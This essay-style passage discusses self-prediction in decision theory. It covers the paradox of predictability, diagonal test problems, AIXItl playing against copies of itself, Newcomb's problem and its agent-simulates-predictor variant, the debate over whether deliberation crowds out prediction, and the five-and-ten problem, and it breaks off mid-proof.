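Philosophers reached these problems through the debate about determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle could predict the whole future. Suppose that such an intelligence lives inside a deterministic world and has to tell its predictions to Ismael's box. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because the intelligence apparently can't be wrong, yet the box apparently can't be predicted.

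Karl Popper published an early argument of this kind in 1950. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise it, he argued that a physical predictor can't contain enough information about itself to predict its own future, and that it can't fully describe its own activity of describing. He also used Gödel's theorem to suggest that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a Gödelian question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would make its responses to them perfectly predictable. Popper himself seems to have doubted how much he had proved.

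In 1960, Donald MacKay considered what a person making a choice can believe about it. Suppose a scientist knows the state of Bob's brain and predicts that he will order tea. If Bob reads the prediction and believes it, his brain is no longer in the state on which the prediction was based. MacKay therefore held that Bob need not accept the prediction, and that his choice is "logically indeterminate" until he makes it. According to Rummens and Cuypers, this argument relies on an unusual idea of truth, under which a prediction is true only if it would stay correct whether or not Bob saw or believed it. They find that implausible, because Bob's order may well depend on what he has read. A prediction of tea in a sealed envelope is surely true if Bob orders tea. MacKay's argument is more convincing as an account of what Bob could reasonably believe beforehand.

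Michael Scriven wanted a stronger result than either. Announcing a prediction can obviously spoil it, but he did not think this a serious threat to predictability, since the predictor can keep quiet. In his version, the prediction is kept secret from the chooser. The chooser has all the predictor's information, can calculate whatever follows from it before the deadline, and wants above all to avoid being predicted. This last condition requires the bonus for surprising the predictor to be larger than the difference in value between the best and worst options. If tea is worth 10 and coffee 8, a bonus of 3 is enough, because unexpected coffee is then worth 11.

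Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will have tea. The chooser works this out too and orders coffee, so the information implied something false. Scriven concludes that the information must either contain an error or imply no prediction at all. The predictor therefore has no correct prediction to keep secret. He adds that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive, and infers that determinism, even if true, does not make every system predictable in principle.

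### Whether both sides can finish

Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The argument requires the predictor to have enough computing time to finish its prediction, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. It also requires the chooser to have enough time to duplicate the prediction and then defy it. But each must work out what the other will calculate. Scriven assumes that both can still finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

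If the predictor and the chooser each have to simulate the other, they can't both finish. Let $P$ be the number of steps available to the predictor and $C$ the number available to the chooser. The predictor can finish only if $P>C$, and the chooser can finish only if $C>P$. A predictor with 2,000 steps can finish simulating a chooser with 1,000, and it will be right because the chooser runs out of steps before learning which prediction to defy. If the chooser has 5,000 steps instead, the predictor can't finish and has to guess.

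For any chooser there could be a predictor with enough computing time to predict its choice, and for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough time to avoid being predicted. Scriven's argument needs a pair in which each has enough time against the other. Lewis and Richardson think that "both can in principle do enough" could mean either claim. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop calculating.

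This seems right about Scriven's version. A chooser that escapes prediction by out-calculating its predictor shows that it has more computing power, not that prediction in general has a limit.

Rummens and Cuypers deny that the paradox has anything to do with speed. They require the predictor to write down its prediction at a fixed time before the choice, and they let the chooser see it. An infinitely fast predictor then has no advantage, because the chooser still has time to react. Without the fixed deadline, such a predictor could beat a slower chooser by waiting until it was too late to react, but that would hardly be a prediction. Ismael agrees that computing power is irrelevant once the predictor has to reveal its answer, because the prediction is then among the causes of the choice.

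Their reply works when the prediction is revealed. It does not answer Lewis and Richardson when the prediction is hidden and a finite chooser must reconstruct it. These are separate cases for someone designing a test. No predictor can succeed if its prediction is revealed to a device that does the opposite, but if the prediction is hidden, the side with more computing power can win.

### Predictions made inside the world

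Rummens and Cuypers trace the paradox to whether the predictor is external, observing the universe from outside, or embedded, and so part of it. In a deterministic universe, the starting conditions fix both what an embedded predictor will write and what the chooser will do. Requiring the two to match adds a third equation to a system with two unknowns, so there may be no solution. An external predictor's answer isn't an event in the universe, so it is a third unknown, and the predictor can always set it equal to the action.

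This also exposes a mistake in Scriven's proof. In the example with the default answer, complete information about the world does imply that the predictor submits "red" and the box shows green. An external observer could derive this outcome. Only the embedded predictor cannot submit the correct answer, because submitting it would change the outcome.

When the chooser's action depends on the prediction, the matching requirement becomes $p=f(p)$, the equation from the proof above. A prediction that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of $f$. A box with two lights can respond to predictions in only four ways.

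| Type of box | Light after "red" | Light after "green" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the prediction | green | red | none |
| Always shows red | red | red | "red" |
| Always shows green | green | green | "green" |
| Obeys the prediction | red | green | both |

Rummens and Cuypers call the obedient case exceptional and expect that such equations will generally have no solution. But most possible response rules have a fixed point. With $n$ possible actions, the share of rules without one is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is 25% for two actions and never exceeds about 37%. This count treats every rule as equally likely, and real choosers may favor some rules over others, but it gives no reason to think that revealed predictions usually defeat themselves.

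Elections provide examples of both problems that a predictor can solve and problems that none can. Scriven reports that Herbert Simon proved a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus one fifth of the share the pollster announces. A forecast of 55% then produces a vote of 55%. Scriven objects that voters may react abruptly when the forecast passes 50%. If the candidate gets 46% after a forecast of victory and 54% after any other forecast, no published number can be right.

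More recent philosophers have asked why a Laplacean intelligence can't exist alongside the box. Ismael answers that no inhabitant of the world can collect enough information. In relativity, tomorrow's events depend partly on influences that can't have reached us today. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, prefers Ismael's earlier view that the laws of nature summarise the world's whole history, including its future. On this view, an intelligence inside the world can't know all the laws before the box has acted.

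Dorst also rejects two easier explanations. The first is that small measurement errors grow over time. They do, but a box can respond soon enough, and tolerate enough error, that an imperfect observer could otherwise predict it. The second, which Richard Boyd suggested in 1972, is that the laws might be impossible to compute, but this would not explain why the predictor also fails in worlds where they can be computed. Other philosophers think no explanation is needed, because a correct prediction that the box then falsifies is a contradiction. That contradiction is reason enough not to use the problem as a test.

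### Checking a proposed problem

We can test whether a problem is diagonal by listing every possible prediction $p$ and the action $f(p)$ that would follow, allowing for any effect of the prediction on the agent or its surroundings. A prediction with $f(p)=p$ is a fixed point. Agents may respond differently, so we repeat this for each kind of agent that the rules allow. If none has a fixed point, the problem is diagonal and can't distinguish a good self-model from a bad one. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) applies a similar filter in game theory. It discards any outcome that the players would avoid if they foresaw it, and looks for one that happens because it was predicted.

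Suppose a machine asks an agent to announce whether it will press the left or the right button, and pays a dollar if the announcement comes true. Announcing a button disables it, so the agent has to press the other. This problem is diagonal because $f(\text{left})=\text{right}$ and $f(\text{right})=\text{left}$ for every agent, where $f$ maps the announcement to the button pressed. No agent can earn the dollar, so the problem doesn't test self-knowledge. Reconnecting the buttons removes the contradiction but makes the test too easy, because any agent can announce "left", remember that one word, and press left.

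Newcomb's problem is not diagonal. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) specifies that the agent does not know the prediction when it chooses. An agent that takes only the opaque box therefore does so whatever the prediction, so $f(\text{one})=f(\text{both})=\text{one}$, and the prediction "one" is correct. Likewise, "both" is correct for an agent that takes both boxes. The two agents receive different amounts of money.

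This depends on the agent not finding out the prediction. If the opaque box were made of glass, an agent could take both boxes when it saw the million and only one when it saw nothing, and no prediction about that agent would be right. An agent that could simulate the predictor before choosing could do the same with the box closed. To prevent this, a designer has to give the predictor more computing power than the agent has, or hide from the agent the information the predictor uses.

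## Telling too little computing power from a missing self-model

An agent can fail a solvable problem because it runs out of time before finishing a calculation that would have given the answer. It can also fail because nothing in its calculations represents its own choice, in which case a faster computer would not help. An AIXItl that gets 1 point against its copy could have failed for either reason, so we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

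### Four comparisons

A tester can separate the two explanations by changing one feature of the problem at a time and checking whether the failure goes away. The following scheme is this reference's own synthesis, not an established method.

1. The budget test raises the agent's limits $t$ and $l$.
2. The swap test replaces the copy with an unrelated program that takes just as long to run.
3. The hint test gives the agent the result of the hard computation for free.
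4. The rival test looks for another agent that succeeds with no larger budget.

| Test | Points to too little computing power | Points to a missing self-model | Ambiguous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The failure disappears at higher limits | The failure persists at every limit tried | The opponent grows with the agent, or a still higher limit might have been enough |
| Swap | The agent also fails against the unrelated program | The agent fails only against its copy | The best move is the same whatever the other program does |
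| Hint | The agent succeeds with the hint | The agent fails despite the hint | The hint tells the agent its own move |
| Rival | No agent with that budget succeeds | A rival that represents its own program succeeds | The rival always makes the same move, which happens to be right |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, AIXItl can pass the swap test without predicting its opponent's move. An unrelated program's move does not depend on AIXItl's, so defecting is the best reply to either move, and AIXItl does as well as possible by defecting. It does badly only against its copy, which points to a missing self-model, but the test doesn't show whether it can predict a program that takes this much computation. To find that out, a tester would have to reward it for, say, matching the program's move.

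In the copy game, a hint that reveals the copy's move also reveals the agent's own move. For an agent that defects whatever it hears, the only true hint of this kind is "defect", which leaves its score at 1. A better hint is that the two machines will make the same move. If an agent knows this and still defects, lack of computing power isn't the reason. AIXItl would probably still defect, because its candidate programs rate each action as if the other machine's move stayed the same.

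In the rival test, a program that always cooperates gets 3 against its copy but 0 against a program that always defects. A more convincing rival reads the other program's code, cooperates if it is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It gets 3 against its copy and at least 1 against any other program. Comparing two programs of 10,000 bits takes on the order of 10,000 steps. To make the comparison, the rival carries a copy of its own code, which is about as small as a self-model can be.

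### The budget gap

AIXItl takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per turn but lets each candidate program run for only $t$. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$, that is about a billion steps for AIXItl and a thousand for each candidate (20 bits is too short for a useful program, but it keeps the numbers small). If a candidate tried to simulate the copy, AIXItl would stop it after about a millionth of the work.

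| $l$ | Steps per candidate ($t$) | Steps per turn for AIXItl | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | about 1 billion | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | about 1 trillion | about 1 million |
| 30 | 1,000 | about 1 trillion | about 1 billion |

In the copy game, every upgrade to the agent also upgrades its copy, so raising $t$ leaves the ratio unchanged and raising $l$ makes it worse. A larger budget therefore can't close the gap. Both explanations predict that AIXItl will still defect at every budget, so the budget test can't distinguish them.

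A tester could keep the opponent at $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$ and give only the agent more time. With 10 billion steps per candidate, and enough bits to describe the opponent, a candidate could simulate the opponent's whole turn. But the opponent would no longer be a copy of the agent, and its moves might not match the agent's. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), criticizes AIXI for defining rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. An agent can't be much bigger than an environment that contains its equal.

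An agent with too little computing power to simulate its copy can still predict the copy's move with the short rule "it does what I do". The rule outputs the agent's own move as the prediction. This takes a few steps whether the copy needs a billion steps or a trillion. The rule works because it predicts how the two moves are related without calculating either. In the same way, anyone can tell that two calculators of the same model will show the same answer to 7,919 × 6,841 without doing the multiplication.

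Since the copy game requires only this relation, the budget gap alone cannot explain why AIXItl would defect. The gap matters more when no such rule is available. If the other machine is an AIXItl with $l=21$, it runs about twice as many candidates, and it may act on one of the extra ones and make a different move. The agent then has to estimate what a much larger computation will do, and knowing its own move may not be enough.

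### A failure of computation alone

In the hash game from *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, the agent sees a string $h$ before it presses a button and a string $s$ afterward, where $h$ is the hash of $s$. To win, it only has to press 1 and ignore both strings. The game contains no copy of the agent and no predictor, and the post gives a specific reason why AIXItl might never learn to win it.

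Each candidate's rating needs a proof that it never exceeds the expected reward under AIXI's mixture. After many rounds, the heaviest programs in that mixture store each $s$ and compute $h$ from it, because storing the 256 bits of $s$ takes less room than storing all 768 bits of $s$ and $h$. To use these programs in the current round, a candidate has to verify that the new $h$ is also the hash of some 256-bit string. AIXI can try all $2^{256}$ strings, but a candidate with a realistic time limit can't. Nor can it assume that $h$ is such a hash, since at most one 512-bit string in $2^{256}$ is.

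The candidate therefore has to allow that the current round may be an exception. Some programs that treat this round as an exception also reverse the payment, so that pressing 0 earns the dollar. On some universal machines, these may be the shorter programs. Each new round brings a new $h$ and the same doubt, so no number of past rounds removes it, and AIXItl could keep pressing 0 forever. The post attributes this to AIXItl's poor handling of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that one has not run. A sensible agent would assume that the new string is a hash, like all the earlier ones.

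A commenter objected that AIXItl should be able to handle this game. The link between $h$ and $s$ has nothing to do with the link between the button and the dollar, so if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail with strings of pure noise. The post's author replied that a proof that the new string is not a hash would be relevant, because it would show that the game had changed. According to the reply, AIXItl treats a string it cannot verify as if it had such a proof. This explains how AIXItl could fail but doesn't show that it does. AIXItl would also fail only on a universal machine where the programs that reverse the payments win, and the post only suggests that such a machine may exist. On other machines, the commenter seems to be right.

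Suppose AIXItl does fail. The budget test would then indicate too little computing power, because a candidate with enough steps to try all $2^{256}$ strings (about $10^{77}$) could settle the question. The hint test would give the same result, because if the tester showed $s$ along with $h$, the candidate would only have to compute one hash. The rival test seems to give a different result, because a program that always presses 1 succeeds with almost no computation. But that program has no self-model either. Its success shows that AIXItl's method demands a calculation the task does not require.

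### A failure that more computation leaves in place

*World-models containing self-models*, a forum post about how AI systems can represent themselves, describes a system with the opposite problem. The system learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward from a state of the world and an action, then plans by searching through possible sequences of its own actions. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

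Suppose that an episode lasts ten turns, working gives a reward of 1 per turn, doing nothing gives 0, and the trap gives 5 once. After the trap, a red light goes on and the system can't work. Because the system has never worked while the light was on, its model predicts the usual reward of 1 for working then. The search scores the trap followed by nine turns of work at 14, and working throughout at 10. The system takes the trap and gets 5, and it will do the same in every later episode.

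A deeper search would not help, since the search already covers the whole episode. The model correctly predicts what happens after every action the system takes, but it never predicts which actions the system will take. A variant of the swap test confirms that the system lacks a self-model. In this variant, the red light means that work no longer earns a reward, and the system remains free to act. It will try working under the light, get nothing, and learn to avoid the trap. It can learn to avoid a loss caused by a change in the world, but not the same loss caused by a change in its own behaviour.

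The post's remedy is to learn another model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, so its predictions include the system's own behaviour. To evaluate an action, the system uses the original model for the first step and the new model for every later step. The new model predicts idleness whenever the light is on, so the trap scores 5, and the system avoids the trap once it expects working to score higher.

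### Newcomb's problem and more training

More computation often helps one agent against another. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard analysed a game in which one agent tries to predict the other's next output and the other tries to avoid being predicted. He proved that the game is an arms race in computing resources for agents with enormous resources, and his software experiments suggested the same for smaller ones. But in Newcomb's problem, extra resources can be useless or harmful.

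Taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains. But the predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the other box.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what happens when an agent learns this game by trial and error. Their learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly picks the action with the higher estimate. In their version the predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, but not the outcome of each random choice, and it fills the box with probability $p$. With rewards scaled down to 10 for the full box and 5 for the other, the average rewards are

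$$\text{one box: }10p\qquad\text{both: }10p+5$$

and the agent as a whole earns

$$p\cdot10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

An agent that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5. Yet at any $p$, taking both earns 5 more, so a learner with accurate estimates keeps lowering $p$. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions it rates highest, it can converge only to a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. In this game, the only such policy is to always take both boxes.

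Longer training doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates more accurate. Less exploration might help, because a learner that settles on one box early and stops taking both never gets an accurate estimate of what taking both would earn, and it can keep earning 10.

This result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. If such a predictor were 99% accurate, the learner would find that taking one box pays far more on average, so it would learn to do that without a self-model.

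### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a variant of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which a stronger agent does worse than a weaker one. He described it for updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent considers what would follow if its own program returned each possible action. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses the following argument.

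1. The predictor does not simulate the agent in detail. It knows which decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons from these facts.
2. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor completely. It does so and learns whether the opaque box is full.
3. The agent is now certain of the contents. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whichever action the agent considers, so the contents no longer seem to depend on its choice.
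4. Taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever the simulation showed. The agent takes both.
5. The predictor can work out steps 2 to 4 without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets 1,000 dollars.

A weaker agent that could not simulate the predictor, and that the predictor could see would take one box, would get a million.

This agent takes both boxes whichever prediction it finds, so the prediction "both" is correct and the problem is not diagonal. The predictor relies on a short argument about the agent, so the two don't get stuck simulating each other.

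Unusually, the agent here fails the budget test when it gets *more* computing power. The hint test shows why. Telling the agent what the predictor had done would put it in the same position it reaches on its own in step 2. The agent predicts well, but its exact prediction makes it ignore how the contents of the box depend on the kind of agent it is.

### Two versions with formal proofs

Vladimir Slepnev found a formal model in which it matters what the agent can prove about the predictor. The model uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two cases.

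In the successful case, the predictor searches through proofs in PA until it finds one that the agent takes one box or one that the agent takes both. It fills the opaque box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second. The agent searches through proofs in ZFC, up to some length, for one showing that an action pays 1,001,000 dollars, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and acts on the first it finds. ZFC can prove that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, because everything PA proves is true and PA can prove the result of any finite computation. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box pays a million dollars. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that taking both pays 1,001,000, so it takes one box. PA can prove that it does, so the predictor fills the box.

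In the failing case, the predictor and the agent swap axioms. The predictor uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, and the agent uses PA with enough time to trace everything the predictor does. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this with a short argument, so it leaves the box empty.

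The successful agent proves how the prediction and its action are related without running the predictor to the end, which is the same kind of shortcut as "it does what I do". The failing agent traces what the predictor did. A commenter under the post points out that the failing agent's axioms do not establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get nothing" but cannot prove "if I take one box, I get a million".

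### Whether the stronger agent makes a mistake

Something similar can happen in bargaining. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human writes 9 after hearing that UDT agents predict very well. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the human could not have predicted the agent in any detail.

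One could say that the UDT agent made no mistake, since 1 dollar is better than nothing. *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* argues along related lines that an agent should consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that doing so supports a form of causal decision theory. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) makes the answer depend on whether Alice believes that the predictor knows more about her decision system than she does. If she does not believe this, taking both boxes is her only optimal choice in the paper's sense. If she expects the predictor to know a great deal more, her only optimal choice is to take one. An agent that can simulate its predictor has some reason to think that the first case applies to it, but it would have been richer if it had chosen as Alice does in the second.

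*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* raises a different complaint, that an agent's payoff in Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem would depend on how it decides as well as on what it decides. In the ordinary problem, the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. In Drescher's variant, the predictor can foresee the decisions of only agents simple enough for it to analyse, so a more complicated agent could take one box and still find it empty.

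A commenter answered with a repeated version in which the predictor is a logical inductor, a program that learns to estimate the results of computations before it can run them. Both the agent and the predictor have a record of all earlier rounds. If an agent keeps taking one box, the predictor eventually learns this, whatever the agent's source code looks like. This makes the payoffs depend on behaviour, but it also gives the agent a reputation to protect. In the last round the agent no longer has that incentive, so it faces the original problem again.

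The commenters also disagreed about whether any decision theory could do well on these problems without doing badly on others. The person who asked the question suspected that none could. Another replied that if one theory suits these problems and a different theory suits the rest, an agent could identify which type it faces and apply the right theory. This assumes the agent can tell the types apart before it simulates the predictor.

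### Whether self-modelling is a separate problem

*World-models containing self-models* expresses doubt that self-modelling is very hard for computable agents, and suggests that they could learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. A bounded system cannot hold infinitely many hypotheses, but with enough evidence it should be able to arrive at any computable one, including an arbitrarily precise model of itself. Solomonoff induction can never arrive at such a model of itself, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable.

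*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* gives a practical reason for an agent to learn a model of itself. An agent deciding whether to buy more computing power can't calculate what it would do with that power, because the calculation would require the power it lacks. The paper suggests that the agent learn a self-model as part of its model of the environment and use it to judge the upgrade.

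Daniel's main critic, a commenter named Jessica, was not persuaded that his remedy for the trap gives the system a real self-model. The remedy predicts the next state but ignores the program that produces the system's actions. If a line of the system's code shuts it down at 40 degrees, and the temperature has never been that high, the system will not predict a shutdown until one has happened, although anyone who read the code could.

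Jessica also pointed out that a hypothesis that runs for $t$ steps has to provide useful information about an agent that runs for $2^l\cdot t$ steps. Nobody had explained in general how it could. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, let a weak agent look up a stronger agent's action probabilities. Jessica saw no obvious equivalent for a finite computer.

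Daniel replied that an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as clever as itself. He accepted that evaluating such a model would require a way to handle logical uncertainty. He suggested that self-modelling is basically an application of the general problem of reasoning about computations too large to run. Jessica agreed, and could not name anything specific that this left out.

The best argument for this conclusion is that an agent's next action is the output of a program, so a reliable way of estimating what large programs will do with little compute would also work on the agent's own program. The hash game shows that agents need such a method even when nothing in the environment resembles them.

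But a lack of computing power does not explain the failure in Drescher's problem. The agent ends up with 1,000 dollars because it already predicts a demanding computation perfectly. If a method that needed less computation gave weaker agents the same certainty, those that reason in the same way would lose the million too. With better prediction, an agent can learn what it and its predictor will do, but not which facts to treat as depending on its choice. Another commenter in the exchange expected that a workable algorithm would not treat the agent as special, "except for correlation between its decision and the agent's output". The right choice in the copy game and in Newcomb's problem depends on that correlation.

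## Deciding what the agent may know about its choice in advance

An agent can use the correlation between its own choice and a copy's move only if it reasons about that choice before making it. A designer must decide what the agent may believe at that point. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is still choosing between. Researchers who study agents that reason by formal proof have found a related problem, in which an agent that can prove too much about its own choice takes five dollars when it could have had ten.

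### The case against probabilities for one's own acts

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd for people to have subjective probabilities for things under their own control. Isaac Levi defended the same view and gave it the name it usually goes by, "deliberation crowds out prediction". The claim covers only the choice the agent is making now. While Anna decides what to order tonight, other people may estimate what she will choose, and she may estimate what she will order next week.

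In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent who is still choosing assigns none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis.

The main argument for it relies on a common way of measuring belief. If 45 cents is the price at which Anna would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains, her betting rate (the price divided by the prize) is 0.45, and many theorists identify this rate with her probability of rain. Now suppose she can bet on her own choice between act A, which she values at 10, and act B, which she values at 12. A bet on A pays out if she does A. If she buys the bet and does A, she gets 10 plus the bet's net gain, so she should buy it whenever the gain is more than 2.

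| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Anna's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 | Buy and do A, worth 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | Decline and do B, worth 12 |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 3 | Buy and do A, worth 13 |

Anna's betting rate for A is supposed to be the price below which she buys the bet and above which she declines it. But she buys at 0.20, declines at 0.50 and buys again at 0.97, so Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for A. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for A either.

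Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on B, the act Anna prefers. Anna would pay any price up to the full prize for this bet, because she can make sure that she wins by doing B. Her betting rate for B is therefore 1. If this is also her probability, she is certain that she will do B, so A is no longer a serious possibility for her and B is her only option. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", because a principle of choice should sometimes rule out an available option, and here there is no option left to rule out.

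Levi allows that an agent could have probabilities for its own acts without contradiction, but he thinks they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and Spohn agrees. To choose, Anna needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like that outcome, but not how likely she is to do the act.

### Beliefs that bets cannot measure

Critics mostly attack the link between probabilities and bets. Rabinowicz argues that when the offer of a bet changes how likely an event is, the bet no longer measures the event's probability, but this doesn't show that there is no probability. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of his high confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. This seems to answer the betting argument, since his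 original confidence was real.

Hájek also rejects Levi's claim that certainty would leave Anna with only one option. She may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to work out which choice is rational. And even if she is certain that she won't drink a shot of petrol with dinner, she is able to, so drinking it is still an option in the sense that matters for choice.

The strong thesis also has awkward consequences for beliefs about other people. If Anna thinks her twin will choose exactly as she does, she can't have a probability for his choice without having one for her own. Or suppose she reads a file about somebody's habits and preferences, estimates an 80% chance that they will order red wine, and then discovers the file is about her. Under the strong thesis, she would have to drop the estimate as soon as she started deliberating, although the evidence for it is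 as good as before. A program that had analysed some source code and then recognised it as its own would be in the same position.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, allows agents to have beliefs about what they are about to do. As Hájek describes Joyce's view, a decision generates its own evidence, so Anna's decision to do B gives her a good reason to expect B. But Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that he and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts some intentions as beliefs and Levi does not. Vavova, replying to Hájek, states the original thesis in terms of what an agent may take into account, and Joyce could largely accept that version.

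Hájek cites Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation against Spohn's claim that such probabilities are useless. In the model, an agent assigns a probability to each option, uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, and raises the probability of any option with a higher expected utility than its current mixture of options. It repeats this until the probabilities settle. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory and initially gives each option a probability of one half becomes increasingly inclined to take both boxes, which makes it less confident that the opaque box is full. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected utilities fall towards 10,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

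### What a test may ask for

If Spohn and Levi are right, a tester shouldn't penalise an agent for having no estimate of its own move while it deliberates. AIXI meets their standard automatically because its formula assigns no probability to its own actions. The lack of such a probability therefore can't fully explain why an agent fails against a copy of itself. To see that cooperating gives a better result, the agent needs only the probabilities of the copy's moves given each of its own moves.

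With imperfect copies, a self-prediction is harder to keep out. Let $A$ be the agent's cooperation and $B$ the other player's. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities in both directions can determine the unconditional ones:

$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)+P(A\mid\neg B)(1-P(B))$$
$$P(B)=P(B\mid A)P(A)+P(B\mid\neg A)(1-P(A))$$

If each move predicts the other with 90% accuracy, the only solution is $P(A)=P(B)=\tfrac12$. An agent that knows all four conditional probabilities therefore has a prediction of its own move, even if its designer didn't want it to have one. To prevent this, the designer would have to withhold the probabilities of the agent's move given the other player's. For exact copies, the equations for $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ both reduce to $P(A)=P(B)$, which doesn't determine the value.

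Levi uses a related calculation to argue that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of each choice given the prediction. To calculate the probability of each prediction given the choice, the agent also needs an unconditional probability for each prediction, and together these determine the probability of its own choice. A tester can avoid the objection by stating how accurate the predictor is given each choice, since evidential expected utility requires no other probabilities.

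On Hájek's and Rabinowicz's view, the tester may at any time ask the agent to predict its own choice. But if the tester rewards accuracy, the question becomes a bet on the agent's own act, which the agent can win by announcing a move and then making it.

Even without a reward, an agent may answer accurately by making a decision instead of using a self-model. If somebody asks Anna whether she will have tea, she may decide to have it and say yes. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that decisions and predictions both give people a view of their future, but that a decision bases this view on their reasons for acting. The paper contrasts Anna's kind of answer with that of a volunteer who has a brain chip through which neuroscientists can control the volunteer's behaviour. When the neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer predicts the walk without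 having decided on it. To test prediction from evidence, a tester should therefore ask before the agent starts choosing, and make sure the agent can't adopt its answer as a plan.

A designer could also have one component of an AI system predict the system's choice and another make the choice without reading the prediction. Liu and Price imagine a person carrying a digital assistant that estimates the probabilities of its owner's next acts. The owner has no such probabilities in the betting sense, but the owner and assistant together do. Whether "the agent" predicts itself then depends on whether the assistant counts as part of the agent.

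### The five-and-ten problem

Designers have a practical reason to keep some self-knowledge from the component that chooses. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty this knowledge can cause with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take a five- or ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

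One would expect it to find no such proof. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true". The theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. With $\Box X$ for "$X$ is provable", this is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

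Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. **The false antecedent.** The agent does not take the ten. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true.
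5. Both halves of P are true. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the agent's code and the payment rule, so the agent's own axioms are enough to prove the conclusion of step 5.
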